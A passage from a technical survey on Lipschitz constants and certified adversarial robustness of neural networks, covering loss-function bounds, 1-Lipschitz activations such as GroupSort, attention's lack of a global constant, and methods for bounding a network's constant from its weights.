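where e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The 2 under the root is unnecessary. Their proof multiplies a squared logit change of at most 2(γ + e) by a squared residual of 2 · loss, which gives 2√(loss · (γ + e)). The published bound is still true, but too large by a factor of √2. For cross-entropy they obtain √(2(γ + e)/p), where p is the true class's probability. As the loss approaches zero, the factor multiplying √(γ + e) vanishes for squared loss but only falls to √2 for cross-entropy.

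A tight bound on squared loss can still be a poor indicator of whether a classification is correct. The example network predicts the right class but has a loss of 4.25, mostly because the first logit exceeds its target. Three zero logits, which don't distinguish between the classes, have a lower loss of 1. The logits (0.4, 0.6, 0), which give the wrong class the highest score, have an even lower loss of 0.72.

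The worst perturbation at ε = 0.1 increases this overshoot, moving the logits to about (3.28, 0.52, 0), where the margin is 2.77. Squared loss therefore rises fastest here in a direction that makes the classification safer.

### Regression and the factor 4B

In regression the target is a number, and overshooting it is a real error. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression*, bound the worst-case squared loss of a predictor h whose outputs and targets all lie between −B and B:

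worst-case loss ≤ (h(x) − y)² + ν · max |h(x′) − h(x)|

The maximum runs over inputs x′ within the perturbation radius, and the paper allows any ν ≥ 3B. The factor should be 4B. The difference between the two squared losses is

(h(x′) − h(x)) (h(x′) + h(x) − 2y)

and the second bracket can be as large as B + B + 2B. The derivation as printed has +y where −2y belongs, which leads to 3B.

A numerical example confirms that 3B is too small. Let B = 1, y = −1, h(x) = 0.9 and h(x′) = 1. The loss rises from 3.61 to 4, an increase of 0.39. The bound on this increase is 0.30 with ν = 3 and 0.40 with ν = 4.

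Two other papers have the right factor. *Highly Adaptive Ridge* (2024) writes out the same factorisation and obtains a Lipschitz constant of 2B plus twice the largest target. *Statistical optimality conditions for compressive ensembles* (2021) gives 4β for outputs and targets between −β and β.

The condition ν ≥ 3B also appears in three of the theorems by Mao and colleagues. Placing all the data at the single input above gives a counterexample to the theorem for ℓp losses at p = 2. Replacing 3B with 4B fixes the step. The error does not affect the training method, because the method treats the weight on the second term as a parameter to tune.

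Their experiments compare this method with training directly on the worst-case squared loss. On a wheat data set with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.01, direct training gave an error of 1.78 under attack. Adding the second term to ordinary squared loss gave 1.62, and adding it to the Huber loss gave 1.01. With perturbations of 0.001, the three methods were indistinguishable.

The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it. Its slope never exceeds the threshold, so it has a global Lipschitz constant without any limit on the outputs.

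### Squared loss on probabilities

Applying squared loss to the softmax probabilities gives the Brier score, ‖softmax(z) − y‖². Probabilities are bounded, so the Brier score has a finite Lipschitz constant over all logits. Its gradient with respect to the probabilities is 2(softmax(z) − y), which has norm at most 2√2 because two probability vectors are at most √2 apart. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so the Brier score's constant with respect to the logits is at most √2.

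This equals the constant of cross-entropy, but for the Brier score it is an overestimate. Take two classes and let p be the probability of the true one. Both entries of the difference have magnitude 1 − p, so the loss is 2(1 − p)², with derivative −4(1 − p) in p. The gradient of p in the two logits is p(1 − p) times (1, −1), which has norm √2·p(1 − p). Multiplying gives

gradient norm = 4√2 · p(1 − p)²

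The derivative of p(1 − p)² is (1 − p)(1 − 3p), which is zero at p = 1/3. At this point the gradient norm reaches its maximum of 16√2/27 ≈ 0.84. With more classes the supremum is the same, and the gradient norm approaches it when p is 1/3 and one wrong class holds nearly all the remaining probability.

| p | Brier score, gradient norm | Cross-entropy, gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 1.400 |
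| 0.1 | 0.458 | 1.273 |
| 1/3 | 0.838 | 0.943 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.141 |

For two classes, the ratio of the Brier column to the cross-entropy column is 4p(1 − p), which is at most 1, so the Brier score is never steeper than cross-entropy. Their slopes differ most for confident mistakes, where cross-entropy has nearly its full slope and the Brier score is almost flat, just below its maximum value of 2.

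Bounding the distance before squaring gives a tighter bound here too. In the example, the Brier score is 0.021, and the constant 0.84 limits it to 0.26 at ε = 0.1. The distance between the probabilities and the label is 0.144, and softmax's constant limits its increase to half of 0.283, or about 0.142. Squaring the sum of the distance and this increase gives a bound of 0.082 on the Brier score, compared with a true worst case of about 0.035.

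### Networks trained with each loss

The constant λ follows from the formula for the loss, but whether training with squared loss also produces a network with a smaller Λ has to be tested empirically. Saito and Roy did this in 2018, citing the λΛε bound of Cisse and colleagues as their reason for expecting smaller constants to help. They trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In their main comparison, the two networks differed only in their loss. Both output softmax probabilities and had one-hot targets, so the squared-loss network was trained to minimise the Brier score, up to a constant factor.

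Its convolutional layers had smaller Lipschitz bounds on all three data sets, by up to a factor of three. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, but accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack:

| Test | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, squared | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Projected gradient, ε = 0.1 | 4.1% | 60.8% | 0.8% | 89.6% |
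| Carlini–Wagner, c = 10 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepFool, 40 iterations | 3.1% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

The projected gradient attack increases the loss in small steps, and Saito and Roy used squared error as that loss when the network had trained on squared error. Squared error is nearly flat wherever the network is confident, so the attack had little gradient to follow. Most of the advantage of training on squared error disappears against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The large gains against projected gradient therefore probably reflect a weak attack more than a robust network.

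The results for the tanh network with random targets support the same conclusion. A targeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 0.6% of MNIST images, but on 77.2% after Saito and Roy adapted it to the network's targets.

Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) changed only the loss on two families of residual networks, using targets at equal distances from one another. Accuracy on the CIFAR data sets was similar for both losses. Squared loss raised accuracy under attack by about 2 to 4 points on one of the wider networks, but the paper describes these networks as far from robust.

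Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked upper and lower bounds on the network's own Lipschitz constant during training on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of MNIST. Under cross-entropy, both bounds grew more than sixtyfold for a network with 256 hidden units. Squared loss produced similar growth, although they had suspected that cross-entropy was the cause because it keeps pushing the weights to grow.

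*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) cites earlier work by Nar and Sastry for the view that gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with a small Lipschitz constant under squared error. In the paper's own experiment, a two-layer network had much wider margins than cross-entropy produced. However, that network was trained on differences between pairs of points, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of squared error.

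Even a real reduction in Λ need not make a network more robust. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions or its vulnerability. In the example, halving W2 halves Λ to 1.41 and changes the logits to (1.5, 0.25, 0). Squared loss on the logits falls from 4.25 to 0.31, while cross-entropy rises from 0.124 to 0.41. Training on squared loss would therefore favour the rescaled network, and training on cross-entropy would favour the original, even though both networks predict the same class for every input.

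This may explain some of the difference that Saito and Roy measured. The Brier score also falls as the logits of a correct prediction grow, but its slope shrinks with (1 − p)², whereas the slope of cross-entropy shrinks with 1 − p. The pressure from the Brier score towards larger logits, and so larger weights, therefore weakens sooner. Dividing each network's margins by its Λ would remove the effect of scale, but Saito and Roy report only the layer bounds.

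## What 1-Lipschitz activation functions contribute

The network's Lipschitz constant Λ is at most the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. The constant of a weight matrix is its norm, and the constant of an activation function is its steepest slope. That slope is 1 for ReLU and several other common activations, so the bound for networks that use them is the product of the weight matrices' norms.

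To prove this, take a function g of one number whose slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Integrating the slope from t to s gives |g(s) − g(t)| ≤ |s − t|. An activation layer applies g to every entry of a vector, so for any vectors a and b

‖g(a) − g(b)‖_p = (Σ_i |g(a_i) − g(b_i)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ (Σ_i |a_i − b_i|^p)^(1/p) = ‖a − b‖_p

Applying a 1-Lipschitz activation function g to each entry of two vectors never increases the difference between corresponding entries. The ℓp distance between the vectors therefore can't increase either, whether the norm uses a sum over the entries (finite p) or their maximum (ℓ∞). The activation layer is thus 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm, however wide it is. If the steepest slope of g is c, the same argument gives a constant of c. No smaller constant is valid, because two vectors may differ in only one entry, close to the point where g is steepest.

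A network with d weight matrices and an activation after each one except the last therefore satisfies

Λ ≤ c^(d − 1) · ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ ⋯ ‖Wd‖

The bound does not include biases because subtracting one output from another cancels them. In the example network, c = 1, so the bound is 2.83, the value its two weight matrices give on their own.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) raises the activation's Lipschitz constant c to the power d, the number of weight matrices, which counts one activation per matrix. If the last layer has no activation, this includes one factor of c too many. The bound still holds when c ≥ 1, but for sigmoid, where c is 1/4, it would be four times too small.

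### Constants of common activations

| Activation | Formula | Where it is steepest | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | every x > 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(αx, x), with α between 0 and 1 | every x > 0 | 1 |
| Absolute value | max(−x, x) | every x except 0 | 1 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | x = 0 | 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + exp(x)) | approached as x grows | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | x = 0 | 1/4 |
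| SiLU, or Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | x ≈ 2.40 | 1.100 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | x = √2 | 1.129 |
| SELU | 1.051x for x > 0, otherwise 1.758(exp(x) − 1) | approached as x rises to 0 | 1.758 |

Luo and colleagues prove the Lipschitz constants for tanh, softplus, sigmoid, SiLU and GELU, and note that earlier work gave sigmoid a constant of 1, which is valid but loose. Treating the last three activations in the table as 1-Lipschitz makes a bound too small.

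GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. Since φ′(x) = −xφ(x), the slope itself has derivative

φ(x)(2 − x²)

which is positive between −√2 and √2 and negative outside. The slope therefore peaks at x = √2, where it equals 0.92135 + 0.20755 = 1.1289. Its lowest value, at −√2, is −0.129, which is smaller in magnitude. The same calculation for SiLU puts the peak where x · tanh(x/2) = 2.

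GELU's Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 by about 13%, and this excess compounds with depth. Twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by 1.1289¹² ≈ 4.3, twelve SiLU layers by 3.1, and twelve SELU layers by about 870. A certificate that left out the GELU factor could overstate the safe radius by a factor of 4.3. A twelve-layer GELU network can reach the full factor. If it has one unit per layer, weights of 1, and biases that bring every unit's input to √2 at some network input, its slope there is exactly 1.1289¹².

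Sigmoid's 1/4 suggests the opposite, that a sigmoid network should be four times less sensitive per layer. But tanh and sigmoid are the same curve up to scale and shift:

tanh(x) = 2 · sigmoid(2x) − 1

One can replace a tanh layer with a sigmoid layer, without changing the function the network computes, by doubling the weights before and after it and adjusting the biases. The two doublings multiply the product of weight norms by 4, which cancels the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4.

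Trained weights have to grow this way for the network to distinguish classes. If every weight norm stayed at 1, twelve sigmoid layers would shrink any difference between two inputs by a factor of at least 4¹², or about 17 million, and all inputs would get practically the same logits.

Some activations act on groups of entries instead of one entry at a time. Max-pooling, which image networks use to reduce resolution, replaces each window of values with its largest. If no value in a window changes by more than r, neither does the largest, so the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling in ℓ∞ is 1. If the windows do not overlap, the constant is 1 in every ℓp norm, because each input value affects only one output.

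Max pooling with overlapping windows can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. With 3 by 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can belong to four windows. If it is the largest value in all of them, raising it by 1 raises four outputs by 1, which changes the layer's output by 2 in the ℓ2 norm. The constant of that layer is 2, and treating it as 1 would halve the bound.

### The slope that ReLU loses

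A designer can guarantee Λ ≤ 1 by keeping the norm of every weight matrix at or below 1 and using 1-Lipschitz activations. For a ReLU network under this constraint, Λ may be much smaller than 1.

The absolute value shows the problem. It has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and one hidden layer with two ReLU units computes it:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Both weight vectors have ℓ2 norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both vectors to norm 1 gives |x|/2, and no other one-hidden-layer ReLU network with these norms can produce a larger multiple of |x|. Far to the right of zero, only the units with positive input weights are active, and far to the left, only those with negative ones. Because the two slopes depend on separate units, their magnitudes add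 up to at most 1, so a multiple of |x| can have a slope of at most 1/2 on each side.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove a limit on networks of any depth that have a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm (largest singular value) at most 1, and activations that are 1-Lipschitz, monotone and applied entry by entry. If the gradient of such a network has ℓ2 norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. Such networks therefore cannot represent the absolute value exactly with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations, because the absolute value is nonlinear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The theorem does not apply when the absolute value is itself the activation, because that function is not monotone.

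This is because, as the gradient travels from the output back to the input, each constrained weight matrix can only preserve or shrink its norm, and each ReLU layer zeroes the entries whose units are off. In the two-unit network, the output weights send equal shares of the gradient to both units, but one unit is off for any nonzero input, so its share is lost. The gradient keeps its full norm only if every unit that receives part of it is on, and then ReLU acts as the identity on those units and the network is linear.

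Anil and colleagues saw this pressure in training. They trained networks on MNIST with weights that limited Λ to 10, and measured the largest singular value of each network's Jacobian at the training images. This value came close to 10 for networks that sort their hidden values, described below, but stayed nearer 8 for ReLU networks. Tighter limits also made ReLU units stay on more often. At worst, about 10% of units were on for every training image, so they acted linearly on those images.

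As Béthune and colleagues point out, the limit on Λ does not restrict which classes a network can predict, since scaling down the logits leaves the predictions unchanged. However, it can weaken the robustness guarantee. For two classes, the 1-Lipschitz score that gives the largest guarantees for a given decision boundary is the signed distance to that boundary, which has slope 1 almost everywhere. A flatter score underestimates this distance and therefore the classifier's robustness.

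### Sorting instead of discarding

GroupSort avoids ReLU's loss of gradient norm. It splits the hidden values into groups of equal size and sorts each group. It is called MaxMin when each group has two values and FullSort when one group contains the whole vector. MaxMin turns (0.5, 1.5) into (1.5, 0.5), while ReLU leaves both values unchanged. MaxMin turns (−0.5, 1.5) into (1.5, −0.5), while ReLU replaces the −0.5 with zero.

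GroupSort only rearranges the entries within each group, so it preserves every ℓp norm of its input. As long as the order within each group does not change, its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which also preserves the norm of the gradient. Integrating along the line between two inputs then shows that GroupSort is 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm. It does not always preserve distances, however. For example, MaxMin sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same output, and it is nonlinear because it folds inputs together in this way.

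A network with MaxMin can compute the absolute value within the norm limit. The input weights (1, −1)/√2 have norm 1 and map x to the pair (x, −x)/√2. MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2, also of norm 1, recover |x|. MaxMin can also reproduce ReLU, as *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes for GroupSort in general. Pairing x with a constant 0 gives max(x, 0), which is ReLU, in one position and min(x, 0), the part ReLU discards, in the other.

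Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how much expressive power each activation leaves a 1-Lipschitz network. This distance is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one probability distribution into another. It also equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages over the two distributions. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to find the function that achieves this maximum, using pairs of distributions for which that function is a cone of slope 1 and the distance is exactly 1, so a perfect network scores 1. They also tested maxout, which keeps only the largest value in each group.

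| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The task favours activations that preserve slope, since the target has slope 1 almost everywhere. Anil and colleagues found that FullSort was often harder to train than MaxMin, so its perfect scores do not make it the best general choice.

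A second test used real and artificial images. The true distance is unknown, but every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on it, so a higher result is better. With weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1, ReLU reached 1.40 on MNIST, MaxMin 2.16 and sorting in groups of nine 2.31. On CIFAR-10 they reached 1.39, 2.08 and 2.23. Limiting only the largest singular value lowered all the results, and MaxMin then reached 1.36 on MNIST, slightly less than the 1.40 ReLU reached with all singular values equal to 1. Replacing the activation therefore recovers only part of the slope if the weight matrices still shrink the gradient.

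### Which functions these networks can approximate

Standard approximation theorems for neural networks allow weights of any size, so they don't cover networks whose weight norms are limited. Anil and colleagues prove that, under certain norm constraints, MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output to any accuracy on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

- The first weight matrix has norm 1 from ℓp to ℓ∞, where ℓp is the norm that measures inputs. In ℓ2, this means that no row is longer than 1.
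- Every later matrix has ℓ∞ norm 1, so the absolute values in a row add up to at most 1.
- Width and depth have no limit.

The first condition ensures that each hidden value changes by no more than the input does, and the second preserves this bound through all later layers.

The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all others if it has two properties. First, for any two points and any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, the family must contain a function that takes those values. A single linear layer can do this. Second, the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs gives both.

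Running networks side by side stacks their first weight matrices, and a stack of two matrices with spectral norm 1 can have spectral norm √2. The proof therefore fails if one limits spectral norms instead. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although in practice they found no 1-Lipschitz function that networks with this limit failed to approximate. That case matters most for ℓ2 robustness. Béthune and colleagues define their class of networks by the conditions of the theorem but train with orthogonal matrices, which need not satisfy them. For example, the orthogonal matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 has absolute row sums of 1.41.

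*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) states that universal approximation requires an activation that preserves the gradient norm. It describes a wider family of these, called Householder activations, which leave a vector unchanged if it lies on one side of a plane through the origin and reflect it in that plane if it lies on the other. MaxMin is a special case, because reflecting (z1, z2) in the line z1 = z2 swaps its entries.

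ReLU can also serve, if the network uses it differently. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Their layer is

x − sWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 2/‖W‖²

The general bound for a residual layer, 1 plus the constant of the correction, could be as much as 3 here, but the true constant is at most 1. The layer's Jacobian is I − sWᵀDW, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − s‖W‖² ≥ −1 and 1, so it cannot lengthen any vector. The argument requires the minus sign and the same W in both places.

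With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and s = 2, the layer turns (x1, x2) into

(x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1)) = (max(x1, x2), min(x1, x2))

which is MaxMin. More generally, any single row W of length 1 gives a Householder activation. ReLU still discards part of the gradient, but the copy of x that bypasses it preserves the norm of the whole. The theorem against ReLU applies to plain stacks of layers and does not contradict this.

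Murari and colleagues prove two approximation theorems for single-output functions on a closed and bounded set, with distances measured in ℓ2. In the first, width and depth are unlimited, and the networks can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly. However, the theorem does not limit the norm of the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer. It instead considers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, which is hard to enforce in training. Existing implementations limit the matrix's norm to 1, so the theorem does not cover them.

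The second theorem fixes the width at d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and leaves only the depth unlimited. The networks have linear maps with explicit norm limits between their residual layers, so every network in the class is 1-Lipschitz. The construction carries a copy of the input through all layers and uses the other three positions to compute maxima and minima of linear functions, a few at a time. Murari and colleagues report no experiments.

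Neither paper's theorems establish how deep a network must be for a given accuracy, or whether training will find the right weights. In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), two-layer FullSort networks easily fitted simple functions for which pairwise sorting needed several layers, but the paper reports no known proof that any fixed depth is enough for all 1-Lipschitz functions.

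A classifier with several logits also needs a theorem that covers several outputs, and Anil and colleagues extend theirs to that case only in ℓ∞. Murari and colleagues' networks can approximate 1-Lipschitz functions with several outputs, but the construction does not guarantee that the networks are 1-Lipschitz.

### Why attention has no global constant

Brau and colleagues note that attention layers, the central component of transformers, are the exception among standard layers. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence, where the weights are a softmax over the token's dot products with every token. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 and linear maps have finite constants, but the layer multiplies the softmax weights by vectors that also depend on the input, and a product of two Lipschitz functions need not be Lipschitz.

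Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that no finite constant exists in any ℓp norm. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token i then has output Σ_j P_ij x_j, where the weights P_ij are the softmax of the scores a·x_i·x_j over all j, and a is a fixed nonzero number. If x_i = 0, all scores are zero and each of the N tokens gets weight 1/N. The derivative of output i with respect to x_i is then

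1/N + a · (variance of x_1, …, x_N)

and the variance can be as large as one likes. For the tokens (0, t, −t) with a = 1, the derivative is 1 at t = 1, 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. In the last case, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. The small change in x_1 shifts weight from −100 to 100, and each unit of shifted weight counts 200 times over. Adding biases does not help.

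One remedy is to restrict the inputs. On a bounded set attention does have a finite constant, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that little is lost because a transformer has finitely many possible inputs. But the constant depends on the bound. For n tokens in a ball of radius r, Luo and colleagues quote a result by Castin and colleagues:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

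Here W_V is the matrix applied to the vectors being averaged, and A combines the two matrices that produce the dot products. With both norms equal to 1 and n = 1,000, the constant is about 122 for r = 1 and about 11,000 for r = 10. In a deep transformer, calculating each attention layer's constant also requires a bound on the outputs of the layers before it, and the layers' constants then multiply.

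A bound by Yudin and colleagues, also given in the review by Luo and colleagues, replaces part of this worst case with the norm of softmax's Jacobian at the actual attention weights. That norm is close to zero when a token attends almost entirely to one other token, so the bound can be much smaller. However, it holds only at the given input, not throughout the ball around it.

Kim and colleagues instead change the layer, replacing the dot product with minus the squared distance between tokens after multiplying both by the same matrix. A token is then always closest to itself, and the weight of distant tokens falls exponentially with the square of their distance, faster than their contribution to the variance can grow. For the tokens (0, 100, −100), the first token attends almost only to itself, and the jump to 57.5 disappears. Kim and colleagues show that the layer can again lack a finite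 Lipschitz constant if the two tokens are multiplied by different matrices.

The bound for this layer holds for inputs of any magnitude. In ℓ∞ it grows with the logarithm of the sequence length N, and in ℓ2 roughly with √N log N. Increasing the sequence length from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens less than doubles the ℓ∞ bound but multiplies the ℓ2 bound by nearly 19. The result does not apply to a transformer already trained with dot-product attention, because the new layer computes a different function.

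## Bounding the network's constant from its weights

For a network without dot-product attention, one can compute a valid Λ from the weights alone. One finds a Lipschitz constant for each layer, multiplies the constants of consecutive layers, and adds the constants of parallel branches whose outputs are summed.

### One constant per layer

A linear layer that multiplies by W turns an input change δ into an output change Wδ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of W, which is the spectral norm in ℓ2, the largest absolute row sum in ℓ∞ and the largest absolute column sum in ℓ1.

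In the example network, the rows of W1 are perpendicular and both have length √2, so W1 multiplies the length of every vector by √2, which is its spectral norm. W2 doubles the first hidden value and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. The product of the two norms is 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

This bound is exact. While both hidden units are on, the network multiplies its input by

W2W1 = [[2, 2], [1, −1], [0, 0]]

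and this matrix lengthens the direction (1, 1) by 2.83. The earlier step from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4) went in that direction, which is why it already gave a lower bound of 2.83. In ℓ∞ the product is 2 × 2 = 4, again exact. In ℓ1 the product is also 4, but the true constant is 3, so the same network can have a tight bound in one norm and a loose one in another.

A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along its input and takes a weighted sum at each position. This is a linear map, and its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of the whole map, not the norm of the kernel written as a matrix. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) has norm √3, but convolving with it triples every entry of a constant signal except at the ends. The Lipschitz constant therefore approaches 3 as the signal gets longer, and using √3 would give an invalid bound.

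Cisse and colleagues correct for this by counting the windows that contain each input entry. With a kernel of width 2k + 1, each entry appears in at most 2k + 1 windows, so the constant in ℓ2 is at most √(2k + 1) times the norm of the kernel matrix. For (1, 1, 1) this bound is √3 × √3 = 3. For (0, 1, 0), which copies its input, the bound is √3, although the true constant is 1. For a 3 by 3 kernel on an image the factor is 3, so ten layers that only copied their input would get a bound of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. No correction is necessary in ℓ∞.

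The Fourier transform avoids the overestimate when the input wraps around at its edges. It splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the convolution's ℓ2 constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. Several of the layers reviewed by Brau and colleagues use this decomposition.

A skip connection, as in a residual network, adds a layer's input to its output and turns a layer with constant L into a block with constant at most 1 + L. Ten such blocks in sequence with L = 0.5 give a bound of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7. For other branching networks, Luo and colleagues prove a bound obtained by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. For networks that are chains of blocks, they also give a version that multiplies a bound for each block, which they describe as significantly tighter. But if the block bounds come from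 the path sum, both methods give the same result, and the block version only saves computation by not listing every path through the network. Ten residual blocks already contain 1,024 paths.

Concatenating two branches with Lipschitz constants L1 and L2 gives a bound of √(L1² + L2²) in ℓ2, while adding them gives L1 + L2. For constants of 3 and 4, these bounds are 5 and 7.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At test time the mean and deviation are stored numbers, so the layer is linear apart from a constant shift, and *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* treats it that way. With a stored deviation of 0.1 and a learned scale of 1, the layer multiplies changes in its input by 10.

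Folding the normalisation factors into the preceding weight matrix before taking the norm can give a tighter bound. For example, if the matrix multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and normalisation then multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two layers together leave the values unchanged. Their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate norms is 100.

Layer normalisation, common in transformers, can't be folded into the weights because it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input. Brau and colleagues note that its gain grows without bound as the variance of a token's entries approaches zero. Software usually adds a small number to the variance to keep the gain finite, but with the common choice of 10⁻⁵ the gain can still reach about 316.

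### Why the product is often too large

A small change to the example makes the product loose. Multiply the second row of W1 by 3 and keep W2:

W1 = [[1, 1], [3, −3]]  W2 = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]]

The spectral norm of W1 is now 3√2 ≈ 4.24, and the product of the two norms is 8.49, but the true constant is only 4.24. W1 stretches the direction (1, −1) most, and the result lands entirely in the second hidden value, while W2 doubles only the first. The product would equal the true constant only if some input change got both stretches in full, and none does. If the bound for a ten-layer network gained an extra factor of 2 at each of the nine joins between layers, it would be 512 times too large.

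Here the mismatch comes from how the weights are scaled. Halving the row (3, −3) and doubling the second unit's outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for any c > 0. The spectral norms become 2.12 and 2, and their product is 4.24, the exact value of the network's constant. Multiplying the original row by 100 and dividing the original outgoing weight by 100 would also leave the function unchanged, but the product would rise to about 849.

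Rescaling doesn't always help. Consider a network with one input and two identical hidden units whose outputs it subtracts:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, and no rescaling of the two units can lower it.

### Tighter bounds and their cost

**Path norms.** To compute a path norm, take the absolute value of the product of the weights along each path from the inputs to an output, then sum over all the paths. For a ReLU network without pooling, one forward pass computes this sum if every weight is replaced by its absolute value and every input is set to 1. For the second network, this pass outputs (4, 6, 0), so if each input changes by at most 1, no logit changes by more than 6. The exact constant in ℓ∞ is also 6, while the product of the largest row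 sums is 12.

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* proves that the path norm never exceeds this product of row sums and equals it when the weights are suitably rescaled. The path norm therefore gives the same bound as the best rescaling, with no need to search for that rescaling. The paper also warns that in networks with max-pooling, one must replace the pooling with the identity before the forward pass, or the result is wrong.

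The bound assumes input changes are measured in ℓ∞. It also holds for ℓ2 changes, since a vector's ℓ2 length is never less than its ℓ∞ length, but it can then be loose when the network has thousands of inputs. Path norms also ignore the signs of weights, so the path norm of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 2, even though the function is always zero.

**Loop transformation.** Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use the fact that ReLU never decreases. Half of ReLU is just a linear function:

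ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2

For a network with one hidden layer, the linear halves combine into ½W2W1, and the remaining part has constant ½. This gives

Λ ≤ ½‖W2W1‖ + ½‖W2‖ · ‖W1‖

The first term uses the norm of the combined matrix, so it accounts for any mismatch between the directions W1 stretches most and those W2 stretches most. Since ‖W2W1‖ is at most ‖W2‖ · ‖W1‖, the bound never exceeds that product. For the second network, the bound is 2.12 + 4.24 = 6.36.

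The method, called LipLT, extends to deeper networks by applying the same decomposition at each layer. The number of matrix norms then grows quadratically with depth rather than linearly, although Fazlyab and colleagues recover much of the lost time by computing them in parallel. Each hidden layer can at most halve the bound relative to the product of the layers' norms, because the second term always retains half of that product.

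**Semidefinite programs.** LipSDP uses more information about each hidden unit. Suppose that between two inputs, the value entering a ReLU changes by Δv and the value leaving it changes by Δh. Since the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1,

Δh(Δv − Δh) ≥ 0

Give each unit i a weight t_i ≥ 0, and look for the smallest ρ such that

‖W2Δh‖² + 2 Σ t_i Δh_i(Δv_i − Δh_i) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for every Δx and every Δh, with Δv = W1Δx. The sum is never negative for an actual ReLU network, so the logits change by at most √ρ times the input change. The condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue, and minimising ρ subject to it is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem.

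For the second network, the weights 4 and 1 turn the left side into

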